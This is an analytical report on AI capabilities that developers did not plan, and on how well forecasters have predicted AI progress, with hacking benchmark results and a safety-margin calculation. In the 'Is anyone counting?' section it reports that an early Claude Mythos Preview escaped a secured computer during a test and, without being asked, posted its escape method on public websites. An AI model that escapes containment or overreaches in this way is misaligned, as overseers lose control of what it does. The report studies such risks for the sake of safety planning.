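GPT-3 also had an ability that OpenAI missed. In 2020 some users noticed that it did better at arithmetic if they got it to write out its working, but the method became widely known only in 2022, when researchers measured its effect. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) showed that adding the words "Let's think step by step" to school mathematics problems raised the share that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly from 10 to 41 per cent, with no change to its weights. Each step the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next token, so it can spread a long calculation over many tokens. Developers now deliberately train this ability into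 models by rewarding such working during post-training.

The company DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on single protein chains, to predict a chain's shape from its sequence of amino acids. But many proteins work as complexes of several chains. Within days of the code's release in July 2021, outside biologists found that they could join two chains with a long artificial linker, run the program as if they were one, and often get a good prediction of how the two fit together. This makes sense because the same forces fold a single chain and hold two chains together. DeepMind had seen a hint of this ability, and its paper noted good predictions for some chains that take their shape only when intertwined with copies of themselves.

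Three months later DeepMind released a version trained on complexes. It made acceptable predictions for about two-thirds of the contacts between different chains, roughly 25 percentage points more than the original program with a linker. The unplanned ability was useful, but well short of what DeepMind achieved by training for the task.

### A video model that solves mazes

Google DeepMind's Veo 3, released in July 2025, makes eight-second videos from a written instruction and a starting picture. That September, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported tests of the model on 62 kinds of visual task, from finding the edges of objects to rolling a burrito. The researchers work at Google DeepMind but used the same interface as any customer. Of the basic perception tasks they tested, video models are explicitly trained for only one, removing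 random speckle from an image.

The researchers ran each of the 62 tasks twelve times and took a single success as a sign that the model has the ability. This rule is generous for tasks a model can get right by luck. If a model has a one in ten chance of guessing right on each attempt, it has a 72 per cent chance of at least one success in twelve. Luck matters much less for a task such as sharpening a blurred photograph, because almost every possible output is wrong.

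"Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" measures the performance of Google's Veo 3 on seven tasks. In five-by-five mazes, Veo 3 found a legal path within ten attempts 78 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for Veo 2, which Google had released three months earlier. If the attempts are independent, Veo 3's success rate on a single attempt could be as low as 14 per cent, so a tester who gave each maze one attempt could easily have thought the model poor at mazes. On edge detection Veo 3 scored 0.77, while the best specialised program scores 0.90. It did worse than guessing on puzzles that required reflecting or rotating an object.

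Another model may have solved some of these tasks. The interface uses a language model to rewrite each instruction before Veo receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this rewriter probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. When they tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task from the picture alone, so the rewriter is unlikely to have solved those.

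Google does not seem to have planned for its video model, Veo, to solve mazes, though the training videos may well include people solving them. Veo also separated objects from their surroundings better when the researchers asked for a green background instead of a white one, possibly because so many videos use green screens. These skills would probably not qualify under the strict rule that Rogers and Luccioni examined, which excludes anything the training data could have taught, but they still count as unplanned if Google did not train for them.

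### Protein design by a general model

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins. The models do this by reasoning and writing code, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 had to design minibinders, very small proteins that bind to a chosen spot on a larger one. The five targets were all human proteins: PD-L1, IL-7Rα, TrkA, VEGF-A and IL-17A (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*).

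For IL-7Rα, GPT-6.2 first proposed how the two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support the interaction. But specialised biology models supplied the amino-acid sequences for its shapes and chose which candidates to test, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). OpenAI's partner, the protein company Onava, tested 322 designs and found evidence of binding in 35 (10.9 per cent), including at least one for every target.

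The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a success rate of 19 per cent. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because some targets are much easier than others. The 10.9 per cent is also the result of using general and specialised models together. Researchers could separate their contributions by giving the specialised models deliberately poor shapes and counting how many of the resulting proteins bind.

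A second round of tests started from antibodies and antibody fragments that already worked, so the high success rates are less surprising. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), 128 bound their targets, and 179 of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies still bound theirs. On MotifBench, a benchmark for designing proteins around a given structural feature, 凤凰网 reports that 43.7 per cent of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8 per cent of RFdiffusion's. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The MotifBench scores come from computer predictions, and nobody has made the proteins.

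It is hard to say whether OpenAI planned any of this. "Intrinsic" means that the models do not need a specialised program to produce a design, but it doesn't indicate what was in their training data. OpenAI had wanted to design proteins for some time. Its *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes an earlier model, GPT-4b micro, that the company trained on proteins for the purpose. Given that history, OpenAI may have deliberately included protein data in a general model, or may only have thought to test for the skill. GPT-6.2 had been public for at most a couple of weeks when the results appeared, and making hundreds of proteins takes time, so OpenAI probably knew of the ability before release.

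### The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before others had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video program FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

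An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it by writing code that uses the flaw to do something the system should forbid. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview a "step-change" in both skills in its system card, the report that accompanies each major model. Its staff established this before release. Their usual tests were little help, because Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges they used from Cybench, a standard hacking benchmark. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that no public benchmark for exploits was hard enough in April. Academic researchers published two harder ones within weeks.

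| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |
| Use a known flaw to run forbidden code within two hours (ExploitGym) | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |
| Take full control of Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |

The gain looks modest in the first row and very large in the other two, probably because a complete exploit is a long task in which every step has to work. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 flaws, or about 17 per cent. But the benchmark's creators estimate that only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws allow an attacker to run forbidden code at all, which would put its success rate at about 27 per cent on the flaws where success was possible.

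### How far ahead of the trend?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index. AI models' scores on it had risen roughly in a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos Preview's lead is much smaller than the jumps of ten years or more that AI Impacts counted, but it is about half the length of the whole trend, which covered little more than a year.

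According to Epoch AI, some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 because several early comparisons used a preliminary version of the model, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, and others used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. Anthropic had also given outside testers an early version before release, and it failed one simulation, of an industrial control network. Epoch AI reports that the April version later completed the British AI Security Institute's Cooling Tower simulation, which no other model had completed, in three of ten attempts.

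The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Among 21 large organisations, newly published serious flaws were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on the search. In curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software whose maintainers had already used several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

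Anthropic's own index of general capability also began rising faster with Mythos Preview, though how much faster varied considerably with the data and method. The company attributes the change to specific advances by human researchers. The online discussion *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes its later statement that Claude Opus 4.7 "lands on the pre-Mythos Preview trend", so the faster pace did not carry over to the next release. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Mythos Preview did not break the trend, given its greater size and the time that had passed, though he considers the renewed ability to build larger models a break in itself. A model can be far above the trend over time and still be close to the trend for its size. The trend over time is more relevant to people worried about attacks next year, and the trend by size to a developer planning a larger model.

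The lead did not last long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives later ExploitBench scores of 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100 per cent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

### Unplanned, or only unlisted?

Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill with software, saying that a model able to "deeply understand and modify complex software" can also find and fix that software's flaws.

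*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post whose author admits having no inside information, suggests instead that Anthropic probably used reinforcement learning on hacking itself. Hacking suits that method well because checking whether an attack worked is much easier than inventing one, and there is plenty of free software to practise on. Anthropic had also been testing its models' hacking for years, so it could have turned the tests into training exercises with little effort. The post's main evidence is that the gains were huge in hacking, substantial in coding and smaller in most other areas. Its author believes such spikes usually come from targeted training.

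That pattern fits Anthropic's account too. Claude Opus 4.6 could complete very few exploits, so a general improvement in long chains of coding work would raise exploit scores more than scores that were already high. But Anthropic's explanation works better for finding flaws, which programmers do every day, than for exploiting them, because few programmers ever have to turn a memory error into control of a browser. Exploitation is also where Mythos Preview stood out most clearly. The scores alone can't show whether Anthropic's account is right, and only Anthropic has the training records.

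*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company left security tasks out of the training. If so, the ability is unplanned by the rule used for the other cases, but it seems odd to group it with aspirin's effect on platelets. Anyone who knew only that a company was training a model to understand and change complex software could have guessed that it would also get better at breaking software, and the AI Security Institute was already testing for that. "Unlisted" seems a better word, because the ability was a foreseeable result of the training but wasn't among its goals. AlphaFold's complexes nearly fit this description too.

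The difference affects whether a test is ready when an ability appears. An unlisted ability can already have tests, even if they are too easy. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model showed continued improvement on self-contained hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, so the institute's harder tests detected the change. By contrast, nobody had a test ready for a video model's ability to solve mazes.

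### Why abilities go unnoticed

Unplanned capabilities often go unnoticed because nobody has tested for them. Customers were already paying to make videos with Veo 3 before researchers generated 18,384 videos to find out what else it could do. Biologists needed only a few lines of code to run AlphaFold on pairs of protein chains, but DeepMind had been working towards a contest about single chains.

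Poor prompting can hide a model's abilities even from people who are looking for them. Wiedemer and colleagues asked Veo 3 to complete symmetrical patterns and varied only the wording of the request. The success rate on a first attempt differed between the best and worst prompts by 40 percentage points for familiar shapes and by 64 for random patterns. They therefore treat all their scores as lower bounds on what the model can do.

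A model may also lack the tools or time it needs. Besides Mythos Preview, only one model on the ExploitBench scoreboard took full control of the JavaScript engine. It did so for 2 of the 41 flaws, and only when run with its developer's own software instead of the standard setup. In the outside tests of Mythos Preview, performance was still improving when the model reached the limit on how much text it could produce, so a higher limit would probably have improved the results.

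### What improvements after training are worth

Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put a size on such gains. They reviewed published methods for improving a finished model, including better prompts, access to tools, software that lets a model work through a task in stages, choosing the best of several answers, and fine-tuning. To compare them, they estimated how much more computation a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement. If a score rises by the same number of points each time training computation doubles, then

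compute-equivalent gain = 2<sup>improvement / points per doubling</sup>.

If each doubling of training computation adds 5 points to a test score and a new prompt adds 12, the prompt helps as much as multiplying the computation by 2<sup>2.4</sup>, or about 5.3. Most of the methods in the review helped as much as multiplying it by more than 5, and some by more than 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the computation of the original training.

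These estimates came from existing results rather than new experiments. They are probably high for an average method, because researchers seldom publish prompts that didn't help and usually test a method on tasks it suits. The gains from different methods also don't simply multiply, since two methods may fix the same weakness.

The more recent figures are in units other than computation. A better prompt raised Veo 3's score by up to 64 points, and the developer's own software added 2 exploits out of 41 on ExploitBench. Converting these gains into computation would require scores from similar models of several sizes. The figures show that elicitation can still produce large gains on newer models, and that the size of the gains varies enormously from task to task.

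Even a gain equivalent to 5 times the computation is awkward for forecasters, because the fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues only predicted abilities that would appear with about 2 to 4 times the computation. A developer could correctly forecast that its models would need 4 times the computation to show some ability with today's prompts, then see that ability in its current model after somebody publishes a better prompt. The developer doesn't control when this happens, because anyone with access to the model could find the better prompt.

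### Is anyone counting?

Nobody appears to keep a public register that could be used to compute how often AI models turn out to have unplanned abilities. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm, but a system can do harm through an ability that everyone knew about, and an unplanned ability can be harmless. System cards would be a good place to start. Anthropic publishes one with every major release, so its cards cover all of those releases, and each card records what the company tested for and found. A year after each release, a researcher could list the abilities people had found that were not in the card. The researcher would have to decide whether the early and April versions of Mythos Preview count as one model or two.

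A register of unplanned capabilities should list dispositions (what a model tends to do) separately from abilities (what it can do). In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told one model that it loved owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The share of the second model's answers naming owls as its favourite animal rose from 12 to over 60 per cent. This happened only when the two models started from the same or very similar weights. Anthropic's system card describes a more worrying case. A tester's simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a secured computer and send the researcher a message. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic had already been using early versions internally without realising how risky they were, partly because its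 automated checks could not imitate long working sessions on a networked computer. Testers can use better prompts and tools to find the limit of an ability, but to learn about a disposition they have to watch what the model does in ordinary use.

The six cases below became known because they were remarkable, so they cannot replace a register. Of the six, the three abilities discovered after release were found by outsiders or curious researchers, and none of the three was an obvious danger. Anthropic found the most dangerous of the six before release, in an area where it already tested every model. This is some reassurance about dangers that developers have thought of.

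| Ability | Training target? | Did the developer foresee it? | Found before or after release? | Who found it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: learning a task from examples in the prompt | No | It suspected so, from GPT-2 | Before | OpenAI |
| GPT-3: solving problems by writing out the steps | Not then, but it is now | No known forecast | After | Users, then academic and Google researchers |
| AlphaFold 2: predicting protein complexes | No, only single chains | It had seen a hint | After, within days | Outside biologists |
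| Veo 3: mazes, edge detection and other visual tasks | Only removing speckle, among the perceptual tasks | No known forecast | After | Google DeepMind researchers |
| Claude Mythos Preview: exploiting software flaws | Disputed | It tested for the ability, but the gain was above trend | Before | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2: designing proteins | Unknown | Unknown, though OpenAI had built a protein model before | Probably before | OpenAI, with Onava |

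## How well have forecasters foreseen AI capabilities?

We can score a forecast only if somebody wrote down a question, a date and a probability beforehand. Since 2021 several groups have collected such forecasts about AI. They cover only abilities that somebody thought to ask about, so they can show how much the results surprised forecasters, but not how often models acquire unplanned abilities.

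### Scores that rose faster than expected

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group launched a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. *AI forecasting one year in* reports that they expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to rise from 6.9 per cent at the contest's launch to 12.7 per cent by June 2022, but it reached 50.3 per cent. They expected 57.1 per cent on the MMLU exam, and the best score was about 68 per cent. Forecasters had considered scores that high very unlikely on both benchmarks. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on recognising images altered to fool the model.

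The size of the MATH error was partly luck, because the record result came out on the day the question closed. But the forecasters had not expected a score above 50 per cent until 2025, so the result would still have surprised them if it had come out somewhat later. A reader commented that the only earlier results came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had answered without writing out their working. Poor elicitation, as well as weak models, may therefore have misled the forecasters.

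Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022, just after this surprise. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the June 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. These forecasts were good, but they covered only two questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 people, some of them experts and others superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. The table shows how likely each group thought four AI results were before they happened.

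| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But the same advances in language models led to all four, so it is fairer to count them as one large surprise. Even without assuming independence, the superforecasters' figures imply at most a 2.3 per cent chance of all four.

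The same participants overestimated progress in carbon capture. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than simply predicting either no change or a continuation of the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow changes.

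A later study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that participants did not expect models to reach this level until 2030. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, matched the team, so safeguards timed to the forecast would have been ready nearly five years late. In a separate comparison, *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8 per cent on the test, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities averaged 22.1 per cent.

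### Where forecasters expected too much

A language model that does well on written tests may not help someone in a laboratory. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to try tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, randomly assigning them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Before the results were known, 77 superforecasters and experts predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, report median forecasts of 12 per cent without language models and 27 per cent with them. The actual figures were 6.6 per cent (about five people) without them and 5.2 per cent (about four) with them.

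With so few successes, the true rate with AI could be anywhere from about 1 to 13 per cent, but the median forecast was well above that range. Virologists were furthest off. Their median forecast for the AI group was 40 per cent, compared with 16 per cent among superforecasters. Forecasters had underestimated how well a model would answer virology questions and overestimated how much those answers would help a beginner.

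In a survey of 421 people about AI progress in 2025, some forecasts were also too high and others too low. The table shows the respondents' median forecasts, from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Question | Value when the survey began | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
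| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

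The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because o3's early results had already raised the best score from 2 to 24 per cent. A one-year forecast is also easier than a three-year one. The forecasters were unusual, in that most had joined through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their largest benchmark error was on hacking, where Claude Mythos Preview later exceeded the trend. Some had guessed that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

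Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. Their median forecasts were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average squared error of these probabilities is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 per cent every time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters, but they gave the lowest probability to the category that includes biological weapons, a danger experts had also underestimated.

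Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten forecasts its author made in January 2026. Five were tasks the author gave AI an 80 per cent chance of being able to do by December, and five were harder tasks given a 20 per cent chance. By mid-August models had clearly managed two of the easier tasks (the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad and a Pokémon game) and probably a third (a simple visual novel). Among the harder tasks, the author thought models had met the forecast about publishable mathematics "in spirit", but they were still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. If the forecasts were well calibrated, models would be expected to manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, so the forecasts look good or slightly too low. The author estimates that progress was 30 to 50 per cent faster than expected,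 but notes that tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI.

Forecasts of benchmark scores have more often been too low than too high, and the forecast for the MATH benchmark was far too low even though it was made less than a year in advance. Some forecasts of what people would do with AI predicted too much, and others too little.

### What the trend lines show

Single benchmarks make poor trend lines because models soon reach the maximum score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that

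score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *α* how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 0.67, and the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is about one year's progress.

Extending the trend in AI capabilities in a straight line from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Ho and colleagues chose that date as a hard test because companies were about to release models trained to reason at length. When they estimated a breakpoint from the data, they found that the yearly rate rose in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units, a factor of 1.95. On artificial data, their method usually detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months. But it also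 reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of the cases where there was none, so a detected acceleration is a reason to look for other evidence.

The research organisation METR times human experts on software tasks and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. This "time horizon" had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months since 2024. METR has since revised its set of tasks. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models' results on both versions and found that each doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. If that ratio held generally, a seven-month doubling time would become 5.8 months with no change in the models.

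The same data can also suggest a slowdown. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the 15 leading models in METR's data and estimated that the turning point, after which growth slows, came in June 2025. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, but they minimised the error in the horizon itself, so the few longest horizons dominate their fit. A second version separates reasoning from other abilities and puts the turning point for reasoning in June 2026. They presented the slowdown as a rival hypothesis rather than a firm forecast.

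Results from spring 2026 do not fit a plateau well. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April, when the longest tasks that any model completed 80 per cent of the time took a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert surveyed forecast that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Mythos, so more than 80 per cent of the forecast rise had appeared within three weeks.

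Progress looks steadier in Google DeepMind's own measurements. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a constant rate up to October 2026, except that Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. The company credited that score to more computation and organisational investment. So a developer can progress steadily for several years and still release a model well above its trend.

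### Two fast changes in mathematics

FrontierMath's organisers launched the benchmark in December 2024. A contributor recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that people expected the first three tiers to be "safe for years", with models scoring no more than 5 per cent. Within months models were scoring 10 to 25 per cent, so the organisers added a fourth tier of research-level problems. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5 per cent in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro then solved six of its 48 problems, or 13 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 per cent. It also solved the last unsolved problem, according to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). The 97.6 per cent score is on a revised version of the tier, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but the increase is far too large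 to be due to the revision.

Traders on the prediction market Manifold had considered this result unlikely. A snapshot of its question *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31, 2026?*, from May 2026 or earlier, shows a 57 per cent chance of a score between 60 and 80 per cent and only a 4 per cent chance of 90 per cent or more. They correctly expected an enormous rise in scores but underestimated its size.

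The smooth trend was consistent with such a rise but did not predict it. Suppose a benchmark's best score is 5 per cent and capability grows by 0.69 units a year. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, the score after 14 months is 21 per cent if *α* is 2, 57 per cent if *α* is 4, and 97 per cent if *α* is 8. Forecasters cannot estimate *α* well while nearly every model scores close to zero. Ho and colleagues had warned that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks for this reason.

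AI also progressed faster in mathematics than in other areas. Epoch AI's overall capability index, which uses the same approach, rose only from 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 166 for GPT-6 Astra. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Someone watching only the overall index would have missed much of the gain in mathematics.

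The other fast change was in unsolved problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong user djbinder took the 100 open problems in mathematics that papers mention most often and counted 32 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. At the earlier rate, that many solutions would have taken more than 34 years, so by AI Impacts' measure this is a discontinuity of at least 33 years.

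None of the forecasts described here covered that list, but some covered the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked when AI would solve one of these problems or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. A late-2025 snapshot of isinlor's *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020), on the forecasting site Metaculus, gave September 2031 as the median date for the next solution by any method. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the prize problems, was proved with AI in November 2026.

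Many of the experts who gave low probabilities relied on a base rate. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the institute announced the prize. That rate was a poor guide once AI systems could work on the problems too, because it reflected only what human mathematicians could do. Others doubted that existing kinds of model could do creative mathematics. Those who gave high probabilities pointed to AI results at the Mathematical Olympiad and on FrontierMath, which turned out to be better evidence.

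There was some warning. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list an AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture on 20 May and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on 19 July. They caution that people announce successes but not failures, so such lists have no denominator. On their benchmark of 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent and four other models solved none. This result is consistent with the 32 per cent, since Bloom chose the problems for their interest and difficulty from those still unsolved in August. Djbinder's list does have a denominator, but it doesn't show how many attempts failed or how much they cost.

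### What the public evidence cannot identify

Forecasters want to know how capability depends on training computation so that they can predict what a larger model could do before anyone builds it. Costa audited the public record up to 12 August 2026 to see whether it contains the necessary data. Of 62 selected systems, 43 had a training computation estimate and 26 had a METR time horizon, but only seven had both. None of the 35 systems with downloadable weights had a time horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed systems had no computation estimate, including all those from 2026.

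A line through those seven points would not show what caused the progress. Between one model and the next, a company may change the amount of computation, the training methods, the data and the effort put into each answer, and testers may change the test. Companies also decide what to disclose, so the gaps in the data are not random. A forecaster can still extrapolate by date, but has little basis for saying what would happen if spending on computation slowed.

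Most of the measurements are also not independent of each other, because METR's programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results. Any error in its tasks or methods could affect most of them at once. Costa calculates that the evidence is as concentrated as if about two sources had each supplied an equal share. Detecting a 10 per cent difference in slope between two versions of METR's test would require about 31 models measured on both, but only seven are available.

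Costa chose the 62 systems for the analysis and does not claim that they represent all models. The audit also leaves out companies' private records, which could support better forecasts because a developer knows how much computation it used and can retest its old models whenever a benchmark changes.

### Forecasts still waiting for an outcome

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The forecasters who wrote it all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant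 speed-up in its own progress, though the two companies could differ.

Other forecasters have revised their views less. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale of technologies. The experts' average had risen by 0.20 points in nine months and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, but gave no central forecast. This is a reasonable statement of uncertainty, but almost no outcome could prove it wrong.

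In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on human and organisational change. The laboratory results for novices fit this view, since access to capable models did not make them capable biologists. The revenue figures fit it less well, because customers' spending grew much faster than even enthusiastic forecasters expected. Slow change in most organisations would also give limited protection against an ability such as hacking, because a few attackers can use it before anyone else adopts it.

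## How often should models be tested, and how far below danger should the alarm sit?

Forecasts of AI progress have been wrong in both directions, sometimes by years. A developer that starts work on safeguards only when a model becomes dangerous will therefore sometimes be too late. It can instead start when a model crosses a warning threshold set below the danger threshold. The safety margin between the two thresholds should depend on how often the developer tests, how fast it can respond, how much ability its tests miss, and how far a new model might jump ahead of the trend.

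### Adding up the margin

Suppose a developer tests every three months, and its models pass the warning threshold the day after a test. By the next test they have improved by another three months of progress. If it then takes two months to put safeguards in place, they improve by two months more. The tests may also understate what the models can do, so that an outsider with better prompts gets results the developer expected only two months later. Finally, the next model may be well above the trend, as Claude Mythos Preview was in hacking, by an estimated seven months. In months of progress at the usual rate,

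safety margin = test interval + response time + elicitation shortfall + allowance for a jump

= 3 + 2 + 2 + 7 = 14 months.

Only the seven months is a published estimate, and the other numbers are illustrative. The 90 per cent range for the Mythos estimate, 3 to 13 months, would give a margin of 10 to 20 months. That range covers the uncertainty about only one model, and the next jump could be larger.

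Two months is probably too little to allow for elicitation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which a developer's computation and the efficiency of its methods both triple in a year, so "effective compute", which combines the two, grows ninefold. At that rate, two months of progress multiplies effective compute by 1.4, but most of the published methods for improving a finished model were equivalent to multiplying it by more than 5. A fivefold increase takes nearly nine months, and allowing for it would raise the margin to about 21 months.

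A developer could measure the shortfall instead of guessing it. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) contains separate forecasts for AI agents with low and high elicitation on three benchmarks, including the hacking benchmark Cybench. The shortfall is the number of months between the two forecasts reaching the same score.

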